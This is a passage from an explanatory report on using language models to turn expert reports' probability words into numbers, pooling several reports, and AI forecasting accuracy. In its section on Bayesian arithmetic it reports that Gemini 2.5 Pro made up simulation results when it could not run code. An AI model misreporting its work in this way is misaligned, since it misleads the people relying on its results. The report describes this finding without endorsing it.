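With a reference of 0.70, a reading of 0.52 and an own forecast of 0.10, this gives 0.25.

One case isn't enough to tell how far the model's belief has moved its reading, however, because the reference value for the phrase may be wrong. If the embassy's "probably" really meant 0.52, the model has read it correctly and *w* is 0. If it meant 0.60, *w* is about 0.13. The problem is worse for "possible". Ulmer and colleagues cite an average reading of 42%, but the range is so wide that almost any answer could be a fair interpretation.

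The ministry can separate them by using the same phrase for several events to which the model assigns different probabilities. Suppose it adds an event that the model forecasts at 0.80, and describes it in the same sentence with "probably". If "probably" simply means 0.52 to the model, both readings will be 0.52. If it means 0.70 and *w* is 0.25, the readings will be 0.52 for the ceasefire and 0.73 for the new event. With many events, the ministry can plot the log odds of the readings against the log odds of the model's own forecasts. The line's slope estimates *w*, and its height then gives the meaning of the phrase.

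Some of that slope may be normal language use, since people also give higher numbers to the same phrase when it describes a more common event. The professional analysts in Stastny and Lehner's study showed signs of leakage in their 61 to 39 split. The ministry should therefore collect human readings of the same sentences and measure how much steeper the model's line is than theirs. This comparison will underestimate the model's leakage if the human readers share its beliefs and let them affect their answers.

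The estimate also becomes unstable when the model nearly agrees with the report. Suppose the report implies 0.70, the model's own forecast is 0.68, and the model reads the report as 0.67. The formula then gives a *w* of about 1.5, although the reading is only three percentage points off. Events on which the model and the experts disagree strongly are far more informative.

### When the model already agrees with the experts

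If a model's belief matches the report, a correct answer doesn't show that the model used the report. Studies of the IPCC's confidence labels show how much a model can guess without the text, although the labels express analytic confidence rather than probability. The panel attaches labels such as "high confidence" to its statements based on the quality of the evidence and the agreement among experts.

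*ClimateX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) collected 8,094 IPCC statements and had models guess the experts' confidence labels. The best accuracy was 47%, and the models consistently overestimated the experts' confidence in statements labeled low or medium.

In *Can Reasoning LLMs Synthesize Complex Climate Statements?*, Lu (2025) repeated the exercise with later models and 612 examples, both with and without the passages of evidence behind each statement. Without the evidence, the models saw only the statement, the report and section it came from, and the definitions of the labels.

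| Model | Accuracy with evidence | Accuracy without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66% | 57% |
| o3-mini | 65% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 41% |

Always answering "high" would score 55%, so the accuracy of the two reasoning models without evidence is less impressive than it looks. But on a measure that gives the three labels equal weight, they scored 0.54 and 0.60, compared with 0.24 for always answering "high". They were therefore using some real information, perhaps from memory of the IPCC reports, general knowledge of climate science or clues in the statements themselves. Lu argues that memory was not the main reason for the models' success, because all three models did better with the evidence, but concedes that the test can't rule it out.

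If a ministry tests a model on old reports about famous events, the model could score well while making little use of the text. Hiding the names and dates would make this harder, though the model may still recognise the event. Reports whose conclusions differ from what the model would otherwise predict are better test cases, because the model can't get them right by relying on its own beliefs.

### Should a good forecaster use its prior?

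One defence of leakage is that a forecaster ought to use everything it knows. Expert reports can be badly overconfident, as those Stastny and Lehner studied seem to have been. If most ceasefires like this one survive their first year, a model that lowers the embassy's 0.70 may give the minister a more accurate probability.

The defence holds if the minister has asked for the model's own forecast. Zahraei and colleagues draw a similar line between asking what a document claims and asking what to do. A model should report a dangerous claim accurately when someone wants a summary, but intervene if someone asks whether to drink bleach. The model's prior must also add useful information that the report lacks, such as a reliable historical rate. If the model's low estimate for a ceasefire comes from the same news stories that the embassy relied on, combining it with the embassy's view counts those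 stories twice. A prior from training data may also be out of date, since the data might not include an agreement signed last month.

Even then, a leaked reading is the wrong way to use the prior. The leakage formula takes a weighted average, so its result always lies between the model's forecast and the report's. Bayes' rule adds up evidence, so its result can lie outside that range. For example, if the three reports, at 0.70, 0.70 and 0.60, have independent evidence, a model that starts at 0.10 should end at 0.92, which is higher than any average of those four numbers.

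The error grows if the ministry's software later combines leaked readings with the model's prior. With a *w* of 0.25, the model's low prior has already made each report look like weaker evidence than it is. Combining these readings with the prior of 0.10 would give 0.57 instead of 0.92, because the software would count the prior four times, once in each of the three readings and once on its own.

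A subtler defence is that nobody can read without background knowledge. This is true, and some of that knowledge should inform an imputed probability. An official who knows that the embassy uses "probably" only for strong cases should read its reports accordingly. But knowledge about whether the event will happen should not affect the number. To tell the two kinds of knowledge apart, the ministry can ask whether the number should change if the reader learned the outcome. If the ceasefire has held for a year, the right forecast of collapse within that year is zero, but Report A still implied 0.70 on the day the embassy sent it.

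An undeclared prior misleads the minister even when it happens to improve the number. It can lead to double discounting, and it can change the reading of an unchanged report when the ministry switches models. An official comparing this month's 0.52 with last month's 0.68 might think the embassy had become more optimistic about the truce.

Telling the model to be faithful is worth trying, but it does not fully solve the problem. Zahraei and colleagues added an instruction to report only what the document stated, without the model's own knowledge, opinion or judgment. Faithfulness to documents the model disagreed with rose from 78.6% to 96.1% for GPT-4o and from 83.2% to 97.0% for DeepSeek-V3, but only from 66.7% to 75.5% for Claude Sonnet. Gemma 3 12B became less faithful. Without the instruction, it had often reported a claim accurately and added a separate note of disagreement, which the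 instruction banned.

Gemma's result suggests that a model should be able to report where its own forecast differs from the expert's. The ministry could request the imputed probability and the model's own forecast in separate calls and print them in labelled fields. For Report A, the output would show 0.70 for what the embassy implies, 0.10 for the model's forecast without the report and 0.38 for its forecast after reading it. The minister could then see that both of the model's forecasts are lower than the embassy's, and ask why.

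## Combining several reports into one probability

The minister wants a single probability of collapse, but the three reports give 0.70, 0.70 and 0.60. Reasonable rules for combining them give anything from 0.67 to 0.98, depending on the experts' prior probabilities and how much their evidence overlaps. No combining rule can correct a misread report, so this section assumes that the three numbers are faithful readings, with a leakage weight of zero.

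### Four pooling rules

The simplest rule averages the probabilities, which gives 0.67.

Another rule averages the log odds and converts the result back to a probability. The reports' log odds are 0.85, 0.85 and 0.41. Their average is 0.70, which again gives a probability of 0.67. The two rules agree here because the reports are close together and none is extreme. If one expert gave 0.98 and another gave 0.50, the average probability would be 0.74, but averaging the log odds would give 0.88. On the log-odds scale, moving from 0.90 to 0.98 takes as much evidence as moving from 0.50 to 0.84, so a very confident expert has more influence. This makes the combined probability more accurate if the confidence is justified, but less accurate otherwise.

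Extremizing pushes an average away from 0.5, usually by multiplying the average log odds by a number greater than one. Multiplying by 1.5 turns the ceasefire's 0.67 into 0.74, and multiplying by 2 turns it into 0.80. The argument for extremizing is that each expert has seen only part of the evidence and is suitably cautious, but the group has seen more. Choosing the multiplier is difficult because it requires a record of past forecasts and outcomes.

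Bayesian addition starts from the experts' shared prior and adds the evidence from each report. As calculated earlier, this gives 0.98 if the evidence is independent.

| Rule | Ceasefire result |
|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.67 |
| Average of log odds | 0.67 |
| Average of log odds, multiplied by 1.5 | 0.74 |
| Bayesian addition from the shared prior of 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Bayesian addition from the model's prior of 0.10 | 0.92 |

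The last row is the model's own forecast, which starts from a prior of 0.10 but still measures the experts' evidence relative to their prior of 0.30. If the software also used 0.10 as the experts' prior, it would greatly overestimate the strength of their evidence and return a probability above 0.99.

Extremizing and Bayesian addition can move the answer in opposite directions. Suppose three teams start from 0.10, and independent evidence raises each team's estimate to 0.40. Extremizing with a multiplier of 1.5 lowers the combined estimate to 0.35, because 0.40 is below 0.5. Bayesian addition raises it to 0.96, because each team's evidence multiplies the odds by six. For rare events such as coups, the prior is a much better reference point than 0.5.

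### Where the experts started

The prior has a large effect even when the reports stay the same. The next table varies only the probability from which all three teams started. It keeps the readings at 0.70, 0.70 and 0.60 and still assumes independent evidence.

| Shared prior | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 |

With a prior of 0.70, the embassy and the institute learned nothing that changed their estimates, and the monitors found some evidence against a collapse. The pooled probability is therefore 0.60, lower than the plain average.

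None of the ceasefire reports states a prior. The ministry could ask the experts what probability they would have given before they looked at their evidence, although they may not remember this accurately. If it uses a historical rate instead, it should show the minister how the result changes with other plausible priors.

### How much of the evidence is shared

Bayesian addition counts evidence twice if two teams relied on the same source. A simple correction, called tempering, multiplies the total evidence by a number α between 0 and 1:

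pooled log odds = prior log odds + α × (sum of the reports' evidence)

With α = 1, the three ceasefire reports count in full and the combined probability is 0.98. With α = 1/3, they count as one report of average strength and the combined probability is 0.67, the same result as averaging their log odds. Averaging is therefore reasonable if the teams all studied the same evidence and only judged its strength differently.

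If the ministry knows what the teams share, it can make a more precise correction. Suppose all three teams used the same satellite photographs, which by themselves have a likelihood ratio of 3. Bayesian addition counts the photographs three times, so the ministry should remove two of those counts.

| What the teams share | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.98 |
| The embassy and the institute have the same evidence | 0.89 |
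| All three used the photographs, and their other evidence is independent | 0.83 |
| All three have the same evidence | 0.67 |

It is often unclear from a report's text which row applies. Reports that cite different evidence may still share a source. The embassy mentions heavy weapons, the institute mentions customs revenue and the monitors mention violations, but the embassy may have learned about the weapons from the monitors. Evidence can also overlap without a common source. Heavy weapons near the line make violations more likely whether or not the truce eventually collapses, so the two observations partly duplicate each other.

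A language model can find some of the overlap. In LEAP, the forecasting system built by Chen and colleagues, the model labels each piece of evidence with the source it appears to come from. A program then groups items whose labels contain the same words in any order, and keeps one item from each group. This removes duplicates when several web pages quote one report, but it can't detect that two embassies spoke to the same unnamed colonel, so an official has to ask the people who wrote the reports.

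If nobody can find out, the ministry should report the range instead of choosing a rule and hiding the choice. Sometimes the range is enough to make a decision. For example, both 0.67 and 0.98 are well above a funding threshold of 0.20. But if the threshold for evacuating staff were 0.90, which falls within the range, the ministry would need to know more about the sources.

### Reading everything at once or one item at a time

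A ministry could skip the formulas, give a model all the reports and ask for one probability. This is easy, and the model might account for connections that a formula would leave out. But the ministry couldn't tell how much each report had contributed or which prior the model had used.

Chen and colleagues compared this approach with LEAP's item-by-item method, giving both the same evidence. LEAP's model describes how strongly each item supports or opposes each possible answer, and a fixed table converts that description into a likelihood. When each possible answer gets its own yes-or-no judgment, "strong support" has a likelihood ratio of about 5.7, close to the 5.4 that the embassy's report implies.

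On 347 tasks, LEAP was more accurate than a single reading for all five models tested. Its Brier score was better for three of them and slightly worse for the other two. The largest improvement was for Grok 4.20 Fast, from 0.297 to 0.192. More than half of the tasks were factual questions converted into multiple-choice form, so the main results are only partly about forecasting.

The researchers also ran controls on 60 of the tasks with GPT-5.4 mini. The calibration error in this table is the average gap between the model's confidence in its top answer and how often that answer was right.

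| Method | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One reading of all the evidence | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| One reading, with LEAP's prior | 0.251 | 0.151 |
| Average of two readings, with LEAP's prior | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| Average of probabilities | 0.239 | 0.112 |
| LEAP without a prior | 0.281 | 0.213 |
| LEAP without grouping shared sources | 0.230 | 0.158 |
| Full LEAP | 0.206 | 0.088 |

Giving the single reading the same prior, and then about the same amount of computation, closed only a small part of the gap, so LEAP's advantage came mostly from how it combined the evidence. Without a prior, however, LEAP did worse than a single reading. Counting shared sources more than once nearly doubled its calibration error, even though grouping them removed less than one item per task on average. With only sixty tasks, the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The improvement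 also appeared on the genuine forecasting questions in this sample, where the Brier score fell from 0.284 to 0.214.

Kevin Murphy got the opposite result in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*. Murphy's forecaster searches the web in steps. After each step, the model rewrites a short summary containing its current probability, the main evidence on each side and the open questions. The model estimates the new probability directly instead of applying Bayes' rule.

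To test a more formal method, Murphy replayed the same searches and had a model rate how typical each set of results would be, from 0 to 10, if the event were going to happen and if it were not. The likelihood ratio was the first rating divided by the second, after adding 0.5 to each to avoid dividing by zero. Asking the model for the ratio directly worked worse, because its answers were too large and often in the wrong direction.

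The comparison covered 80 questions and used the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − the square root of the Brier score), so higher is better. The model's informal judgments scored 70.4, and the best of the formal versions scored 65.7. Ignoring the searches and keeping the prior scored 63.1. The formal versions also needed heavy tempering. The best value of α was never above 0.35, and for one version it was zero, meaning that giving the scored evidence any weight made the forecasts worse. The formal versions scored lower than the informal judgments even though Murphy chose each α on the same questions used for scoring, which should have favored the formal versions.

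Several differences between the two studies could explain why they disagree. LEAP removes items that share a source before adding anything up, while successive web searches on one question are likely to keep finding the same facts. Murphy's informal method keeps an organised summary, which makes it a stronger baseline than reading a pile of documents once. The two systems also obtain their likelihoods differently. The evidence suggests that a formula works badly when its likelihoods are poor or its evidence overlaps, but it doesn't show that a formula is generally more accurate than a model's judgment.

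Neither system was designed for expert reports. A web page about troop movements is evidence, but an embassy's statement that "the ceasefire will probably break down" is a conclusion that already includes the embassy's prior. The software would count that prior again if it scored the statement as new evidence. It should either work backwards from the conclusion, as in the calculation from 0.30 to 0.70, or score only the embassy's underlying facts.

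A formula is still the better choice for the ministry, mainly because an official can check it and change one assumption at a time.

### Several models, or several copies of one

A ministry might instead have several models read the reports and compare their forecasts. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested this on 202 forecasting questions. Three models forecast separately, read one another's numbers and reasoning, and then forecast again. The researchers scored the median forecast with log loss, which penalises giving a low probability to what happened, so lower scores are better.

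When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all had the same information, discussion reduced the loss from 0.501 to 0.481. Discussion among three copies of one model did not reduce it. Schneider and Schramm suggest that copies share the same biases, so reading one another's work adds no independent perspective. Treating agreement among copies as independent support would be another form of double counting.

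Adding another model to judge between the forecasts may not help. In Murphy's preliminary tests, a model that read the reasoning from several runs and produced a final forecast did worse than a simple average of the runs' probabilities.

### How well models update on evidence

A model that combines the reports itself has to change its probability by the right amount as it reads. Researchers can measure how well it does this only in cases where they know the right amount.

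*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed models 100 flips of a possibly biased coin and had them predict the next one after each flip. If all possible biases are equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads is the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of flips so far plus two. After three heads in four flips, for example, it is 4/6, or 0.67. The seven open models generally adjusted their predictions in the right direction, but the smaller ones often stayed too close to 0.50, and the larger ones often went too far toward 0 or 1.

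In another of their tests, which is closer to reading expert reports, models received messages from simulated patients, some of whom exaggerated or downplayed their symptoms. The strongest models became about 80% sure of a patient's style, but didn't reliably use this to correct their estimate of how urgent the case was. Stating the inferred style in the prompt helped several models. A ministry that knows an embassy tends to exaggerate should therefore say so in the prompt, or build the correction into its formula, even if the model could work it out. The models tested were from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which are now old.

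Newer models are much better at the mathematics. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models the prior and all the relevant probabilities for invented protein types and experiments, then compared the models' answers with exact Bayesian ones. Models that answered immediately did badly. With step-by-step reasoning, newer models were nearly exact on the simpler problems. On harder problems that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results when it couldn't run code, but came close to the correct answers when it could.

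This is reassuring about arithmetic, but the ministry could add its three log odds in a spreadsheet. Its harder task is to find the experts' prior and the overlap in their evidence, both of which Filbry and colleagues supplied in full.

They also found that models' probabilities often contradict one another across separate conversations. For example, a model might put the chance of collapse at 0.70 in one conversation and the chance that the truce holds at 0.45 in another. For almost every combination of model and rule, more than half of the tests exposed a contradiction. When the model answered the related questions in one conversation, contradictions fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The ministry still needs separate conversations to keep the model's own forecast from influencing its readings, so the ministry's software should request each probability once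 and calculate the related ones, such as the chance that the truce holds.

### "You learned" and "someone said"

The way a prompt introduces evidence also affects how much a model changes its probability. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) gave models a short scene and a statement about it, then added a sentence that made the statement more or less likely. For instance, if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. The paper introduced the added sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

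When the sentence was presented as something the model had "learned", the probabilities shifted in the expected direction on average in all 15 combinations of model and settings, by 16 to 29 percentage points. Presenting it as something "someone said" clearly reduced the shift in 13 of them, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. These results cannot show whether the models shifted too little or too much, because the data gave only the correct direction of each change. Some discount for hearsay is sensible, but nobody had established how large it should be.

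In the three configurations that Jhang tested first, "someone said" also made the models move in the wrong direction more often. For the small model OLMo 2, supporting sentences raised the statement's probability by 14.4 points when introduced with "learned" but only 4.7 with "said", while opposing sentences lowered it by about 26 points with either wording. A ministry therefore can't undo the effect by multiplying every update by the same number. It should introduce all its reports with the same wording, so that differences in phrasing don't affect their weight.

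### Giving some experts more weight

Equal weights are hard to defend if the monitors have a much better record than the embassy. Roger Cooke developed a method that sets the weights by testing experts on questions whose answers the organisers already know. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) adapts it to panels of language models, scoring each model by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answers. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.90 scores −0.11 on that question, while one that gives it 0.01 scores −4.6, so confident mistakes lower the average sharply.

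In their standard version, an expert's weight is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities the expert gave to the right answers. Suppose this mean is 0.60 for the embassy, 0.60 for the institute and 0.80 for the monitors. The weights are then 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, which give a weighted average of 0.66 for the ceasefire. That is almost the same as before, because weights matter little when the experts nearly agree.

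The results for panels of models were similar. On a standard test of academic knowledge, weighting three strong models by performance instead of equally raised their combined accuracy only from 93.9% to 94.0%. For seven models of mixed quality, accuracy rose from 92.1% to 94.3%. On a harder test, the mixed panel's accuracy rose from 83.8% to 87.8%, but the best single model scored 88.0%. If one expert is clearly better than the rest, a ministry might do equally well by listening only to that expert.

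The method needs enough past questions to tell skill from luck, and they should resemble the new one. Four ceasefire forecasts from an embassy are too few. Performance weights also don't account for shared evidence, since a weighted average of the ceasefire readings can never exceed 0.70, however independent the evidence is. To account for both skill and shared evidence, the ministry could weight each report's evidence inside the Bayesian sum, as LEAP does. Counting the monitors' evidence at half strength would lower the result from 0.98 to 0.96.

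### The weights a model chooses for itself

A model that reads all the reports together will give some more weight than others, even if it isn't asked to. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting descriptions of an invented person, place or organisation, and measured how much naming a source for each description changed the models' choice. Overall, the models favoured governments over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers.

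These preferences make some sense, but models could switch to a less credible source's claim when it appeared more than once, even though the repetition added no evidence. If the ministry's files contain the institute's report and four news articles quoting it, a model may count these as five independent sources. Removing the copies before the model reads the files is a simple precaution. Schuster and colleagues also reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% with further training, but most ministries will not train their own models.

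Asking a model which of two sources is more credible doesn't reliably show how it weights them. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model named one source as more credible but had favoured the other when resolving a conflict.

Language models may give more weight to a source's popularity than to its reliability. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a particular news outlet had given a different answer, and recorded how far they moved toward it. The 132 outlets varied separately in popularity and in reliability, as measured by a combination of existing ratings. The models moved further for the more reliable outlet about as often as they would by chance. They relied on popularity about twice as much as on reliability, though neither had much effect. Newer and larger models were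 no better at distinguishing reliable sources.

Prompting a model to rate the source's reliability before answering was one of the simple instructions that helped. But numbers in a prompt have unpredictable effects. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributed wrong answers to a source and described it as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. As the stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%, Gemma went from following the wrong answer 1.3% of the time to 58.6%, and Claude from 2.6% to 20.3%, while GPT-5.4 changed little. Any of these responses might be reasonable, depending on how confident the model was in its own answer. This is a problem for the ministry because the same sentence about an embassy's record would have a different weight in each model.

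A model may also weight sources by characteristics that should be irrelevant. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), the prompt gave every source a reliability of 0.8. One model declined to use the source 46% of the time when the description indicated a Black person, and 9% of the time when it indicated a white person. When the model did use the source, its trust was slightly higher for Black sources than for white sources (0.85 against 0.81). Counting the refusals, however, its effective trust was lower for Black sources (0.69 against 0.78), a bias that an audit of only the model's answers would have missed.

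The ministry should therefore set the weights itself and keep them in the formula. The model can read each report without its author's name, unless the name helps to interpret the wording, and the program can apply the weight afterwards.

### Keeping a dissenting report visible

A pooled number can hide a serious disagreement. Readings of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.60 average 0.67, and so do readings of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10. In the second case, somebody is badly wrong or knows something the others don't, so the minister should hear about the disagreement.

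Murphy describes five runs of the forecaster that estimated the probability that the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. Their average was 0.57, but one run gave 0.28 because it noticed that the site used fixed map images, which someone would have to edit by hand. The name did not appear, so the dissenting run was closer than the average. Averaging lost most of the value of that run's observation, but an official who saw the reason for the low estimate could have checked it.

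Suppose the monitors had put the chance of collapse at 0.10, because both sides had started sending fighters home. The ministry's output could show the pooled result with and without their report:

| Rule | All three reports | Without the monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Bayesian addition from 0.30, independent evidence | 0.77 | 0.93 |

LEAP produces this kind of comparison automatically. The change in probability can understate a report's importance when the combined probability is already near 0 or 1, so the output should also give each report's contribution in log odds. Here the embassy and the institute contribute +1.69 each, and the monitors contribute −1.35. The ministry should print the sentence that gives the monitors' reason next to those figures.

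An official should then check whether the monitors were forecasting the same event as the embassy. The monitors may have meant a return to full-scale war, while the embassy would count any formal withdrawal from the agreement. Chen and colleagues describe such a mismatch in a forecast of Apple's highest share price on a particular day. Recent prices were around $250, and their system automatically rejected an item that gave $190. The rejection was correct because $190 was an analyst's long-term target, not a forecast for that day. But the system applies this test only to numerical questions with a prior based on past data. A ministry has no comparable prior for a ceasefire, so its software should send an unusual report to an official and never delete it.

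## How accurate the resulting probabilities are

The ministry can now print the model's own forecast beside the experts' pooled probability. Researchers have scored models' forecasts on many thousands of questions, and the best systems are now about as accurate as very skilled human forecasters. Those scores measure the accuracy of a model's forecasts, not its fidelity in reading a report.

The forecasting research still matters to the ministry because it shows how far to trust the model's own forecast, which is printed beside the experts' number. It also shows what tends to happen when a model sees a human forecast before making its own.

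### From trailing crowds to matching superforecasters

In 2024, the best language models were roughly as accurate as a crowd of human forecasters. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, by Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, describes a system that looked up news articles, reasoned about them and averaged several forecasts. It was nearly as accurate as the combined forecast of people on competitive forecasting websites. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, by Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, compared the median forecast of twelve models with the median of 925 people on 31 questions and found no significant difference in accuracy. With so few questions, though, the test could have missed a small or moderate difference.

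Superforecasters, the people who consistently do best in forecasting tournaments, are more accurate than a crowd. Janna Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested newer models on 464 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The models' Brier scores were better than the crowd's but still significantly worse than those of a group of expert forecasters. According to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, the election forecaster Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two.

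Cowen was much closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, a Brier score of 0.117, and Grok 4.20, run a year later, 0.102. Superforecasters scored 0.017 lower, which is better, and the institute extrapolated that models would catch up in November 2026. These differences are small. Someone who always gave 66% to the outcome that happened would score about 0.117, while 68% would score about 0.102 and 71% about 0.085, the superforecasters' level.

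### The standings in late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on events that haven't happened yet. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. A program generates the other half from databases, including ACLED, which records armed conflict. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system came from Cassi AI, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, has several models forecast, and gives their reasoning to another model that produces the final number.

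AI systems had already caught up with the superforecasters on the database questions in May. Those questions may favour models, because they reward looking up figures and working out historical rates. A question about one ceasefire is more like the market questions, which often need judgment about a single unusual event. Cassi's system now ranks slightly above the superforecasters on the market questions too.

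Superforecasters last gave ForecastBench their predictions in 2024. They answered different questions from the current systems, so the institute has to adjust the comparison statistically for how hard each set was. It planned to collect new human predictions in autumn 2026.

Metaculus makes a more direct comparison in its FutureEval tournaments, where a team of ten professional forecasters (the "Pros") and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions in the same months. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. The bot team's score is zero if the teams did equally well and negative if the Pros did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives this score for six seasons.

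| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros were still ahead in the summer, but their lead was far too small to measure reliably with these questions (p = 0.935). Individual Pros kept more of an advantage, with nine of the ten beating every bot in the spring and four doing so in the summer.

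Metaculus also split the spring season's scores by question type. The bots were ahead by 3.47 on numerical questions and behind by 2.51 on the 63 yes-or-no questions. These samples are small, but the yes-or-no result matters to a ministry asking whether a ceasefire will collapse.

Adding more bots did not help. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, because the weaker bots worsened the median forecast.

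Most leading bots are specialised programs that use a commercial model to run several searches and forecasts. A commercial model with a simple prompt does less well. The June 2026 version of Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 19.5 and Gemini 3 Pro 18.0, though both models are now out of date. The top Pros score 36 on the same scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimated in November that general models were about six months behind the specialised programs and would match top humans by the end of the year.

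Bots have also done well in open competitions. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August a bot led the summer Metaculus Cup, which people and bots enter together, and that bots held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with one of the forecasting companies, had written that models could not compete with the best human forecasters on political questions.

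### Inside one forecasting system

Companies rarely publish how their forecasting systems work, but *AIA Forecaster* describes one that Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a model research a question separately. Each copy decides what to search for, using the results of one search to choose the next, then writes out its reasoning and gives a probability.

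Single runs were unreliable because one might miss an important article and another might rely on the wrong historical rate. A plain average of the runs was much steadier, and most of the more sophisticated ways of combining them did no better. Having a model read all the forecasts and choose a final number was substantially less accurate than averaging, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. Murphy's preliminary tests had the same result.

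The supervising model worked when it was given a narrower job. It looks for points on which the runs differ, such as a disputed fact or a missing historical rate, and does new searches to settle them before giving a probability. A final statistical correction then moves that probability away from 0.5. In a ministry, the equivalent of the extra search is a phone call to the embassy.

On two ForecastBench rounds whose outcomes were already known, the system had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters. It did slightly worse than the market price on a harder set of 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets. But combining its forecasts with the market's gave better results than the market alone, so its forecasts must have contained information that the price did not reflect.

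### When the model sees a human forecast

Unlike a system that starts from the news, the ministry's model receives the experts' judgment, so the most comparable experiments are those in which a model is given a human forecast.

In Schoenegger and colleagues' second study, GPT-4 and Claude 2 each made a forecast, saw the median forecast of the human crowd, and revised. Their accuracy improved by 17 to 28%, but a plain average of each model's first forecast and the human median was more accurate still. Both models are very old now, and newer ones may revise better.

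ForecastBench is a larger and more recent test. Each of its market questions comes with the market's price from ten days before forecasts are due, which the superforecasters also saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum analysis, calculates the score a forecaster would get by copying that price. The table shows Brier Index scores as of August 2026, where higher is better.

| Forecaster, on market questions | Brier Index |
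|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without the price, the baseline models were barely better than a coin flip. With it they did much better, but still worse than if they had repeated it unchanged. Of the 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 scored significantly worse than the price they had seen. None was demonstrably better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, though Cassi and the superforecasters came close.

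The baseline models lack the search tools of the leading systems, so 51.5 is not a fair measure of what AI can do alone. Comparing 68.1 with 70.9 is more useful for the ministry. A model that receives a good human forecast and then gives its own may just be returning a slightly less accurate version of the human one.

It can also be hard to tell how much of a good forecast is the model's own work. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to the institute's July announcement, notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been given. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself published the figure. In a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, an AI system did as well as the market, but its written rationale for one of those decisions showed that it had relied heavily on market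 data. If a ministry's model is given the embassy's 0.70 and then forecasts 0.68, the minister should not treat the 0.68 as a second opinion.

### Why a weaker forecaster can still help

A model doesn't have to be better than the experts to improve on them. What matters is whether it tends to disagree with them in the right direction. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, put this into a formula. If *g* is the human forecast and *f* is the model's, the combined forecast is

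*g* + λ × (*f* − *g*)

where λ sets how far to move from the human forecast toward the model's. At λ = 0 the model has no influence, and at λ = 0.5 the result is a plain average. The best λ depends on how the model's disagreements line up with the human errors. If the model is usually higher than the experts when the experts turn out too low, and lower when they turn out too high, λ is positive. If its disagreements are unrelated to their errors, λ is zero, however large the disagreements are.

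Suppose a panel gives each of ten ceasefires a 0.60 chance of collapse, and six collapse. A model gives 0.90 to five of them, of which four collapse, and 0.10 to the other five, of which two collapse. The panel's Brier score is 0.24 and the model's is 0.25, so the model's forecasts are slightly worse. But averaging the two probabilities for each ceasefire gives a Brier score of 0.20, which is better than either. The average combines the panel's accurate estimate of how often such ceasefires fail with the model's partial ability to tell which ones will, and it moderates the model's probabilities, which were far too extreme.

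Tiwari and colleagues tested the idea on 4,974 resolved yes-or-no questions, each with an existing forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. Four open models made separate forecasts without seeing the existing one. A program the researchers call a competence gate then learned from earlier questions how much weight to give each model, with separate weights for each source of existing forecasts.

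| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Existing forecast, after calibration | 0.0757 |
| Best model alone | 0.0946 |
| Gated mix of the two | 0.0732 |

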